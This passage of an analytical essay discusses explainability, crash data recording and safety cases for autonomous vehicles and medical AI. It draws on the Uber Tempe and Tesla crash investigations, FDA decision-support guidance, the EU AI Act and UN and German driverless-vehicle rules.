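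The second row would be hardest to fill for a model trained *end to end*, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In a system built from separate modules, engineers can trace an error to its source fairly easily, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out. An end-to-end model may never produce a label such as "bicycle". If the Tempe car had used one, the record might have contained only images and a path that continued straight ahead. (Neither NHTSA document states how Tesla trained FSD, so the Tesla crashes can't serve as a test of this.)

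Developers can also train an end-to-end model to output labelled objects, but they have to show that the path it chooses depends on those objects. They can also save the model's internal values. At ten cycles per second, with a million two-byte values per cycle, 30 seconds would take 600 MB. Investigators can't interpret these values without further analysis. A written reasoning trace is easier to read, but it is weak evidence of the cause unless tests show that the path depends on it.

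Simple records can answer some questions about a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. Local authorities first reported that the driver-assistance system was engaged (Engadget, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicated that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The pedal record shows who was controlling the speed, but not whether FSD had detected the end of the road, which is one of the issues in the family's lawsuit (Transport Topics, 2026).

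### Running the decision again

Engineers should first replay the recording unchanged and compare the resulting labels and plans with those from the drive. If they differ, any explanation of the replay may not apply to the original decision. Once they match, the engineers can use the slow explanation methods.

At ten frames a second, the Tempe car had 56 frames between first detecting the woman and hitting her. An attribution method that hides parts of each frame in 2,000 different ways, at 10 milliseconds per run, would take about 19 minutes to process them all. Comparing the resulting attribution maps for "bicycle" and "other" might show which part of the data changed the label.

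An engineer could erase the bicycle from the camera, lidar and radar data and see whether the software then labels the woman as a pedestrian. If it does, the bicycle probably contributed to the error. If the engineer erases it from only one or two of the three, the software may respond to the contradiction between sensors.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking would therefore have taken about 1.4 seconds to build up, but only 1.2 seconds were left when the software recognised the emergency. After the crash, Uber let braking increase by up to 20 metres per second squared each second.

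| Change | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 63 km/h |
| Brake 1.2 seconds before impact, original limits | Impact at 56 km/h |
| Brake 1.2 seconds before impact, later limit | Impact at 37 km/h |
| Brake 2.5 seconds before impact, original limits | Car stops about 5 metres short |

Removing the one-second pause alone would have made little difference. Predicting the woman's path correctly at 2.5 seconds would have prevented the collision, even if the brakes still built up force slowly.

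Uber also ran a September 2018 version of its software on the crash data. It told the NTSB that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result comes from Uber itself, and because the new version contained several changes, the test doesn't show which mattered most.

Uber's system disabled Volvo's automatic braking for the drive, so the braking system recorded nothing about the woman. Volvo had to simulate how it would have responded, using 20 variations of her movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result optimistic.

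### When a replay misleads

A replay can make a car look safer than it was if it leaves out delays. Suppose an overloaded processor took 400 milliseconds to process the frame in which a pedestrian first appeared. In a replay on an office computer, the same model processes that frame in 80 milliseconds and brakes in time. The engineers may conclude that the model was sound and the brakes were at fault, when the cause was the overload.

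A replay of the car's decision should deliver each input at its recorded time and skip any frame that the car skipped. If the recorded times suggest an overload, the team should repeat the run on the same type of computer as the car's, with the other programs running. Even then, small differences in the order of calculations can change a borderline label, so the team should run the replay many times and report how often each result appears.

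A replay also becomes less reliable once the simulated car acts differently from the real one, because the recorded images show the road from the real car's position. If the simulated car brakes four seconds earlier, it will soon have a different view, and the pedestrian might react differently too. The recording supports a claim about when braking would have started, but claims about what would have happened after that depend on a simulator.

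Video can also mislead people by understating how much was visible at the scene. The woman in Tempe becomes visible in the dashcam recording only about two seconds before impact, which makes the collision look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Their *ethical black box* would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why a machine caused an accident. They argued that this is essential for deciding who is responsible, and that the public is unlikely to trust such machines without it.

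The Tempe car recorded much of this information because Uber was developing the system and wanted the data. Cars on sale may record less. NTSB (2026), reporting on fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, lists the lack of federal data-recording requirements for partial automation as a safety issue.

One objection is privacy, because the recorder films passers-by and stores where the owner drives. A camera facing the driver is more intrusive still, although one provided some of the most important evidence in Tempe. Overwriting the video unless an incident occurs removes most of the problem. Blurring faces in the saved clips protects people, but the images then differ from those the pedestrian detector received, so a replay may not reproduce the detector's original output. It is better to encrypt the original for investigators and blur only the copies that others see. *Advancing Explainable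 Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) still lists privacy-preserving use of data as a subject for research.

Access is the harder problem, because the manufacturer usually holds both the recordings and the software that reads them. Three days after the Katy crash, Tesla's head of AI published the company's reading of the data. The NTSB released its own more than three weeks later. The two agreed about the accelerator, but the public could not check Tesla's reading until the NTSB's came out. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the main evidence that FSD was on was the driver's statement (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026), which only the car's logs could confirm.

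Official records don't fully solve this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal filings, and Senator Markey's office (2026) complains that companies have to report little safety data. Manufacturers object that full logs would expose trade secrets. That is a reason to restrict raw sensor data and model weights to investigators, but a weak reason to withhold a timeline. The NTSB published every change of label in the Tempe crash without publishing Uber's code, which was enough for outsiders to understand why the car didn't brake.

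## What the law asks for in vehicles, emergency services and medicine

Under US law, the time a doctor has to review a program's advice helps determine whether the program is a medical device and therefore subject to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's nonbinding guidance on how it currently interprets the law. The 29 January version replaced one issued on 6 January.

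### When medical software escapes device regulation

A program that advises doctors escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions in the statute. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, lists them. In simplified form:

1. The program doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
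3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

The nodule model fails the first condition because it analyses a scan. It therefore counts as a device, no matter how good its explanations are or how much time the radiologist has to review them.

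An explanation matters mainly for the fourth condition. The FDA recommends telling the professional who the program is for, what inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is known or missing for this patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is still a device even though the doctor has plenty of time, partly because it doesn't show which key variables influenced its recommendations. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available. The three-line sepsis alert with its full chart one click away follows the same principle.

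Even a good explanation doesn't satisfy the fourth condition when the task is urgent, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. A program that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore regulated as a device, and adding exact Shapley values to the alarm would not change that.

The FDA argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but the experiments on time pressure gave mixed results. The rule can be justified without this claim, because a nurse with ten seconds can't independently check an alert, whether or not time pressure makes people more trusting.

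### Where "time-critical" begins

The guidance doesn't set a number of minutes or hours that makes a decision time-critical, but it gives pairs of similar programs, one for time-critical decisions and one for decisions that aren't. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for programs in the left column, as long as they meet the remaining conditions.

| No enforcement intended | Regulated as a device |
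|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

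These pairs leave a wide gap between one day and 90 days. In another example, a program uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict hospital admission for heart failure. The FDA treats this program as time-critical but doesn't state how far ahead it predicts. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance left the same uncertainty.

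According to Covington, the FDA moved the limit from the third condition to the fourth in its January revisions but kept the same overall approach. National Law Review found leftover wording under the third condition in the 6 January version and suggested it might be an oversight. The 29 January version removed a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages.

A supplier near the boundary should plan for device regulation unless it can show that users have time to review the advice. The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the fourth condition and mentions usability testing, so timing doctors as they review realistic cases would provide useful evidence. The exemption also covers only advice to people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, so it may exclude many emergency dispatchers.

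### What image triage software may show

US rules limit the explanation that can accompany an urgent scan. Triage software analyses images and notifies doctors of those that need early review. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the software does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a location in the original image. It also can't remove a scan from the reading queue, so the usual review still takes place.

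A supplier might try to put the mark on a separate preview image instead. The FDA's *Product Classification* makes this hard to justify, because it defines the software as providing no information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. A stroke alert that marks the suspected blockage would therefore probably need clearance as another type of device. The official online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) has separate classes for medical image analysers and for detection and diagnosis software.

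The restriction plausibly helps because a doctor who receives only a notification has to examine the whole scan and can't be drawn to the wrong vessel by a mark. But without the mark, the doctor takes longer to find what the software detected and to dismiss a false alert. To address the risk of error, the regulation requires the manufacturer to show before sale that triage is effective, for example through a shorter time to review, and to describe in the labelling when the software may fail.

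In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software, including triage software, from *premarket notification*, which requires a company to submit its evidence before selling a device. The American College of Radiology describes the request as a partial exemption with added controls. Such an exemption would weaken oversight of urgent alerts, although FDA guidance treats that oversight as necessary when users have no time to check.

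### Three groups under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by product and use, not by the time available for a decision. Its main safety duties cover *high-risk* systems, which its annexes identify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed these duties and changed Article 2, on scope, but left the text of Articles 12 to 14, Article 86 and Annex III unchanged.

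| | Vehicles under type-approval law | Emergency call and patient triage systems | Diagnostic devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Annex I, Section B | Annex III, point 5 | Annex I, Section A |
| Articles 13 and 14 (transparency and human oversight) | Don't apply directly | Apply | Apply, unless the Commission limits them |
| Article 86 (right to an explanation) | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies only if the device is also listed in Annex III |
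| Start of high-risk duties | No date in the Act | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under type-approval law, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI in these vehicles, mainly those on classification, road testing and changes to other laws. Under the Omnibus, vehicle law is expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", so carmakers may eventually face similar duties.

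Diagnostic software is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most such software. Under the amended Article 2, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, so the nodule team can't yet know exactly which duties will apply.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and properly use its output. The instructions must cover the system's limits and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand those limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Neither article prescribes heatmaps, Shapley values or any other explanation method, and a clear confidence level with good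 staff training might satisfy both.

The Act doesn't exempt urgent triage from human oversight. The FDA assumes a hurried professional can't properly review the advice, while Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible in proportion to the risk and the context. For a cardiac arrest alert, this probably means the dispatcher can see what the alert recommends, knows how often it is wrong and can ignore it with one action.

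Systems first sold before the high-risk duties apply don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that sells the first copy of its nodule model in July 2028 can keep selling identical copies in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many dispatch centres, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Who has a right to an explanation

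Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision was based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text, also describes the right as limited to Annex III systems.

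Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services or triage emergency patients, but not diagnosis as such. On this wording, Article 86 lets a patient ask the dispatch centre for an explanation if software ranks their call as low priority and the ambulance comes late. It gives no such right to a patient whose cancer the nodule model misses, although other laws may entitle them to their records or to an account of their treatment.

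The right may be hard to use in some emergency cases. In Copenhagen, dispatchers often ignored the cardiac arrest alert, and a decision made against an alert may not be "based on" it. If the software missed an arrest and showed no alert, a court would have to decide whether the absence of an alert counts as an output. A supplier might also argue that the alert isn't high-risk because it only prepares for a human assessment. The supplier would have to document that claim, which would be weak for an alert meant to change which ambulance goes out.

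Software that ranks emergency patients by their scans could be both a medical device and a patient triage system. It would go through the medical-device approval procedure, but the right to an explanation would still apply. The Omnibus does not state which starting date applies to such software, so its supplier should plan for the earlier one.

The Omnibus did not postpone the right in Article 86, which applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

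The dispatch centre can give this explanation after the emergency, using a record of the call, the software's output and the dispatcher's response. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The articles don't list every input that engineers would need to reproduce a decision, so a centre that stores only the legal minimum may be unable to explain why the software ranked a call as it did.

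### UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the world federation of motoring organisations, however, reports in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the forum adopted two instruments.

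Countries that apply the *UN Regulation* approve vehicle types under it and recognise each other's approvals. New UN Regulations normally take effect at least six months after governments receive notice, which suggests early 2027 for this one. The *Global Technical Regulation* binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. The United States takes part only in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, so the June vote created no new duty for carmakers there.

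GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed Global Technical Regulation, which would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor and report on its vehicles after sale. The manufacturer would also have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on this argument instead of a single pass mark. A separate draft document explains how to apply both instruments but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

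These duties concern the safety of the whole system, and none of those in the summary requires the car to explain a braking decision to its passengers. They still create a need for deferred explanations, because a manufacturer that must report a dangerous event and can't work out why it happened will struggle to argue that its safety case still holds.

The instruments also contain data-recording requirements, which the drafters were still amending in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, shows how narrow such requirements can be. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else, and it requires a recorder that stores the time of events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and serious failures. In the Tempe crash, such a recorder would have shown that the car was driving itself,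 but not that the system kept changing how it classified the woman.

### Germany's rules for driverless vehicles

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, it must first enter a minimal-risk state, which usually means stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.

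In effect, the law requires an explanation for a person, but only after the vehicle has removed most of the time pressure.

The same law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves and interventions by the supervisor. The required data include position, speed, acceleration, software status, weather and commands sent from outside, but not camera images or the objects the software detected. A developer who wants to replay a decision therefore has to record more than this law requires, subject to privacy law.

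### Who must be able to understand what, and when

| Person | What they must be able to understand | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinician using exempt software | The basis for each recommendation | Before relying on it | Binding statute, with the details in non-binding FDA guidance |
| US clinician receiving an image triage alert | That a scan needs early review, but not where to look | When the alert arrives | Binding regulation |
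| EU dispatcher or triage nurse | The system's output and limits, and how to override it | During use | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU patient affected by emergency triage | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Afterwards, on request | Binding, probably with practical effect from 2 December 2027 |
| EU radiologist using a diagnostic device | The system's output and limits, and how to override it | During use | Binding from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits the duty |
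| German technical supervisor | The proposed manoeuvre and the situation around the vehicle | Before approving the manoeuvre | Binding national law |
| Vehicle approval authority | Why the manufacturer considers the system safe | Before approval, with reports after sale | Binding where a country applies the UN Regulation, once in force |
| Crash investigator in Germany | Who or what controlled the vehicle, and how it moved | After the crash | Binding national law, which doesn't cover detected objects |

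## Arguing that the chosen explanation makes the system safe enough

The new UN rules require carmakers to produce a safety case, which is also established practice in healthcare. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes how a safety case works. The case starts with a claim, such as "this model meets its safety requirement", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. It also marks the claims that still lack evidence. An explanation can serve as evidence for one of these smallest claims.

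### Explanations as evidence

Jia and colleagues use the example of a model for patients on a ventilator, which breathes for them through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long raises the risk of pneumonia. The model predicts whether a patient will be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour, and the safety requirement is that this prediction is timely.

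One branch of the safety case concerns the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so their records may have taught the model to call patients ready too soon. The researchers trained one version with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The version trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready. The researchers then estimated how each training case z had affected that error:

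influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a case, ∇L is how that error changes with the model's weights, and H describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. A positive result means that giving training case z more weight would increase the error on the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients whose tube had been put back in, and Jia and colleagues left all such patients out of the final training set. Excluding them was reasonable, but the detailed evidence comes from one test patient.

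Another branch of the argument concerns whether the model relies on medically sensible factors. The most important factors, averaged over the whole dataset, were how sedated the patient was, how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, its operating mode and two airway pressures. These agree well with clinical knowledge, and ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. However, an average can hide a factor that matters only for a small group of patients.

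To test robustness, the researchers searched for small changes that would reverse one patient's prediction. Every example they found changed at least five of the model's 25 inputs. They accept that one patient isn't enough. Such a search can also miss a smaller change that would have reversed the prediction.

Jia and colleagues left the branches on data quality and software correctness undeveloped, and they expect that a model like this will often need clinical trials. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves.

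In a related experiment, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two networks for the same ventilator task, with accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 percent. Explanations showed that the slightly more accurate network gave more importance to age and gender and agreed less well with clinical knowledge. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this.

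### Which hazard, and what action

An explanation reduces a hazard only if it leads a person or a program to do something different. A safety case should therefore name the action as well as the explanation:

| Explanation | Who or what acts on it | Action | Hazard reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of each input | Developer or regulator | Rejects or retrains the model | Reliance on an irrelevant factor |
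| Object class, position and confidence | Runtime monitor | Brakes | The planner ignores a detected pedestrian |
| Named findings on a scan | Radiologist | Checks them and overrules the model | A wrong diagnosis leads to wrong treatment |
| Replay of a recorded decision | Engineers | Change the software | The same failure happens again |
| Heatmap on the dashboard during braking | Driver | None in time | None |

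McDermid and colleagues divide explanations into those produced before, during and after a prediction. The first row belongs before operation, the fourth after it, and the other three during it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find explanations useful in practice while driving, but suggest that powerful models may still be justifiable if explanations help people investigate incidents.

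Describing a decision does not justify it. The Tempe recording shows that Uber's software waited one second before responding to the emergency, but not whether that delay was acceptable. The people who chose the delay have to justify it, so the safety case has to include their reasons.

### When delay causes harm, testing carries the burden

Automatic braking should give little or no live explanation, because the driver can't use one and, as the delay experiments suggest, any time the car spends waiting for it makes a collision more likely. The evidence for safety then has to come from tests.

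Tests can easily miss rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in n attempts on average, testers need about 3n independent tests without a failure. Showing that braking fails at most once in 10,000 emergencies therefore takes about 30,000 successful tests. At five minutes each, they would occupy a test track day and night for more than three months. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the situations built into it. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so 30,000 successful stops at crosswalks would not have revealed the failure in Tempe.

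This weakness is a good reason to use slow explanations during development. For example, if heatmaps suggest that a pedestrian detector responds mainly to legs, engineers can test it on people behind bicycles and pushchairs, and use the test results rather than the heatmaps as evidence. The weakness doesn't make live explanations any more useful, because a rare failure leaves the driver no more time than a common one.

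Jia and colleagues mention two further options. Engineers can use mathematical verification to prove limited properties, for example that small changes to an input won't alter the output. They can also measure how much of a network their tests activate, though researchers disagree about whether this is a good measure of test coverage.

### When an expert can review, detail may catch errors or hide them

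One can argue that a detailed explanation is itself a safety measure, because a radiologist with time to study it can notice that the model relied on the wrong thing and overrule the model.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think that current methods are unlikely to explain predictions for individual patients, and they caution against requiring medical AI to be explainable. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* applies the same criticism to mental health care. Clinicians may believe that a post-hoc explanation gives the reasons behind one patient's prediction, which current methods can't do. They may then feel reassured by an explanation that contains no evidence that the prediction is right.

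The clinician experiments support part of this criticism, since explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by less than three percentage points over plain advice and didn't reliably correct wrong advice. Many medical models have even less supporting evidence. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found that none of the studies using explanation methods had fully validated the explanations with clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* found few forward-looking studies of whether explanations reduce errors or improve treatment.

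*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits these criticisms and defends a role for explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism also concerns decisions about individual patients, so it is a much weaker argument against using explanations to find shortcuts before release.

A hospital can count the explanation as a safety measure in its safety case if its own experiment shows that clinicians catch more of the model's mistakes with the explanation than without it. Without that result, the hospital should assume the explanation has no safety benefit, and it still has to check that the explanation does no harm.

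### Whether validated accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often doesn't need explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also caused harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London argues that if a model without an explanation diagnoses more accurately than a simpler one, choosing the simpler one puts patients at risk for no proven benefit.

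London applies this to a well-known pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. Researchers often use the example to argue for models that people can read. London answers that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that hospitals should use it only for that purpose. Using it to decide who can safely go home would be dangerous.

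Restricting each model to the decisions it has been tested for is sound advice, but a team has to know about a problem like this before it can write the right restriction. The team would find the problem by looking at how the model treats asthma, not by checking its accuracy on past patients.

Accuracy also changes between hospitals, as it did for the pneumonia and breast-mass models described earlier. CLP Magazine also reports that X-ray models lost half their accuracy on images meant to represent new hospital systems. London accounts for this by asking for tests on varied data, trials against standard care and regular checks after release, but each hospital needs many cases to measure accuracy. To measure a detection rate of about 90 percent to within 5 points, a hospital needs about 140 confirmed cancers. If one scan in 50 shows cancer, it needs about 7,000 scans, which take just over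 three weeks to collect at 300 a day, and confirming the diagnoses can take months more.

A local test can show that accuracy has fallen but not why. In the X-ray study, the researchers used heatmaps and generated images to identify which features the models relied on. If the cause is a scanner marking, for example, the supplier can warn every hospital with that scanner before each one discovers the problem.

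The model's autonomy also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous systems that lack explanations, but not against all medical AI that lacks them. London's argument is therefore easier to accept when a doctor can compare the model's output with other evidence.

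### Whether to use only interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can understand. One of her reasons, as Jia and colleagues summarise it, is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it.

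A simplification, such as a road map, can still be useful if its users know where it is inaccurate, but users of post-hoc explanations usually don't know this. If one explanation in ten misdescribes the model, a radiologist cannot tell which one.

The usual reply is that interpretable models are less accurate on complex data. In the ventilator example, the chosen neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. Given one patient who is ready and one who isn't, logistic regression would rank them wrongly more than twice as often. However, the other models compared were all standard ones, not interpretable models designed for this task. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which takes the same position as Rudin, most people never try to build one. The comparison therefore supports Jia and colleagues' choice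 among the models they tested, but doesn't show that an equally accurate interpretable model is impossible.

Images and sensor data are a harder case for Rudin's position, because a single pixel or laser reading means nothing to a person. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* suggests that developers may prefer black-box models because people consider them better at tasks such as image recognition. But IAIA-BL, the prototype model for breast masses, classified the edges of masses about as accurately as an unexplained network did, so having image data is not enough reason by itself to skip trying an interpretable model.

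For a car, a partly interpretable system may be the best compromise. The detector that finds pedestrians in camera images can be a neural network, while the planner compares manoeuvres using scores that an engineer can read. Rudin's objection would still apply to the detector, so the safety case needs evidence beyond the planner's scores that the detector finds pedestrians.

A written reasoning trace doesn't make a driving model interpretable in Rudin's sense, because the path may depend only weakly on the text.

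### Choosing by decision instead of by sector

Driving and medicine both involve some decisions that are urgent and others that allow time for review, so giving brief explanations for driving and detailed ones for medicine may not suit every case. For example, a stroke team may have minutes to act, and a crash investigator may have months.

McDermid and colleagues' analysis supports the objection. They organise explanation needs by recipient and situation: a regulator needs a global explanation before approving a system, an investigator needs local and global explanations after an incident, and a clinician needs an explanation at the time of the decision. Regulators and investigators have these needs in any industry.

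A single product can need a separate safety argument for each use. The supplier of the nodule model, for example, needs one for the clinic and another for the emergency department, because evidence that a detailed explanation helps radiologists in the clinic doesn't show that a short one is safe in the emergency department.

The sector still largely determines which laws apply, what data the model uses and how the developer can test it, so it is a reasonable place to start looking for methods and requirements. But it can't determine how much time a recipient has.

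Choosing an explanation method separately for each decision has its own risk, because the software that generates explanations for later review may share a processor with the braking software. The safety case therefore has to cover the whole system as well as each explanation.

### Two safety arguments side by side

The table outlines a safety argument for an emergency-braking function and one for a lung-scan model. A real safety case would cover many more hazards.

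| | Emergency braking | Lung-scan model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car brakes in time for pedestrians within its stated speed and weather limits | Radiologists using the model miss no more cancers than they do without it |
| Hazard | The car brakes late or not at all | A radiologist accepts a wrong "benign" result and treatment starts late |
| Explanation before the action | Class, position and confidence for a runtime monitor, and none for the driver | Named findings, each with a marked place on the scan |
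| Action it allows | The monitor brakes if the planner doesn't | The radiologist checks the findings and overrules the model |
| Explanation afterwards | A replay of recorded decisions, with slower methods | A review of missed cancers and overruled results |
| Evidence needed | Braking tests that include rare situations, tail latency on the car's own computer, and tests with the explainer switched off or failing | Accuracy at this hospital, accuracy for each finding, faithfulness tests, and an experiment that includes the model's real mistakes |
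| What would defeat the argument | Braking slows when the explainer runs, the monitor misses the same pedestrians as the planner, or a common situation is missing from the tests | Radiologists catch fewer errors with the explanation, the findings don't mean what their names suggest, or accuracy falls after a change of scanner |

In the braking argument, the monitor's value depends on whether it fails independently of the main detector. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor, using its own sensor, misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. But if a tenth of the detector's misses happen when ice covers both sensors, the combined rate rises to about one in 9,200, more than ten times as high. If the monitor only reads the detector's list of objects, it can't catch any of the detector's misses, and the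 rate stays at one in 1,000. The team should therefore test the two together in bad conditions instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

The scan argument doesn't account for cancers the model fails to mark, which a better explanation can't help radiologists find. Suppose 200 patients a year have cancer, and the model fails to mark 20 of the cancers and marks another 10 but calls them benign. Radiologists catch 5 of those 10 with plain advice and 7 with named findings, so the explanation prevents two missed diagnoses. The 20 unmarked cancers have no finding to check. If radiologists come to rely on the marks and examine unmarked scans less carefully, they could easily miss more than two additional cancers. The safety case needs another measure for this hazard, such as having the radiologist read each scan before seeing the model's output.

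The hospital's argument also depends more on its explanations than the braking car's does. The team could remove every explanation meant for a person from the car, and the claim about braking would still hold, provided the monitor kept its inputs. If the hospital removed the named findings, radiologists would lose a way of catching wrong results, and the hospital would have to show that advice without them is safe enough.

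Both arguments can become outdated. Jia and colleagues recommend regenerating the explanations whenever the model changes, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using explanations from real operation to update the safety case. The car's argument might need updating after a near miss of a kind the tests didn't cover, and the hospital's after a rise in the share of results that radiologists overrule. Each team should decide in advance how large a change would make it restrict or withdraw the system.
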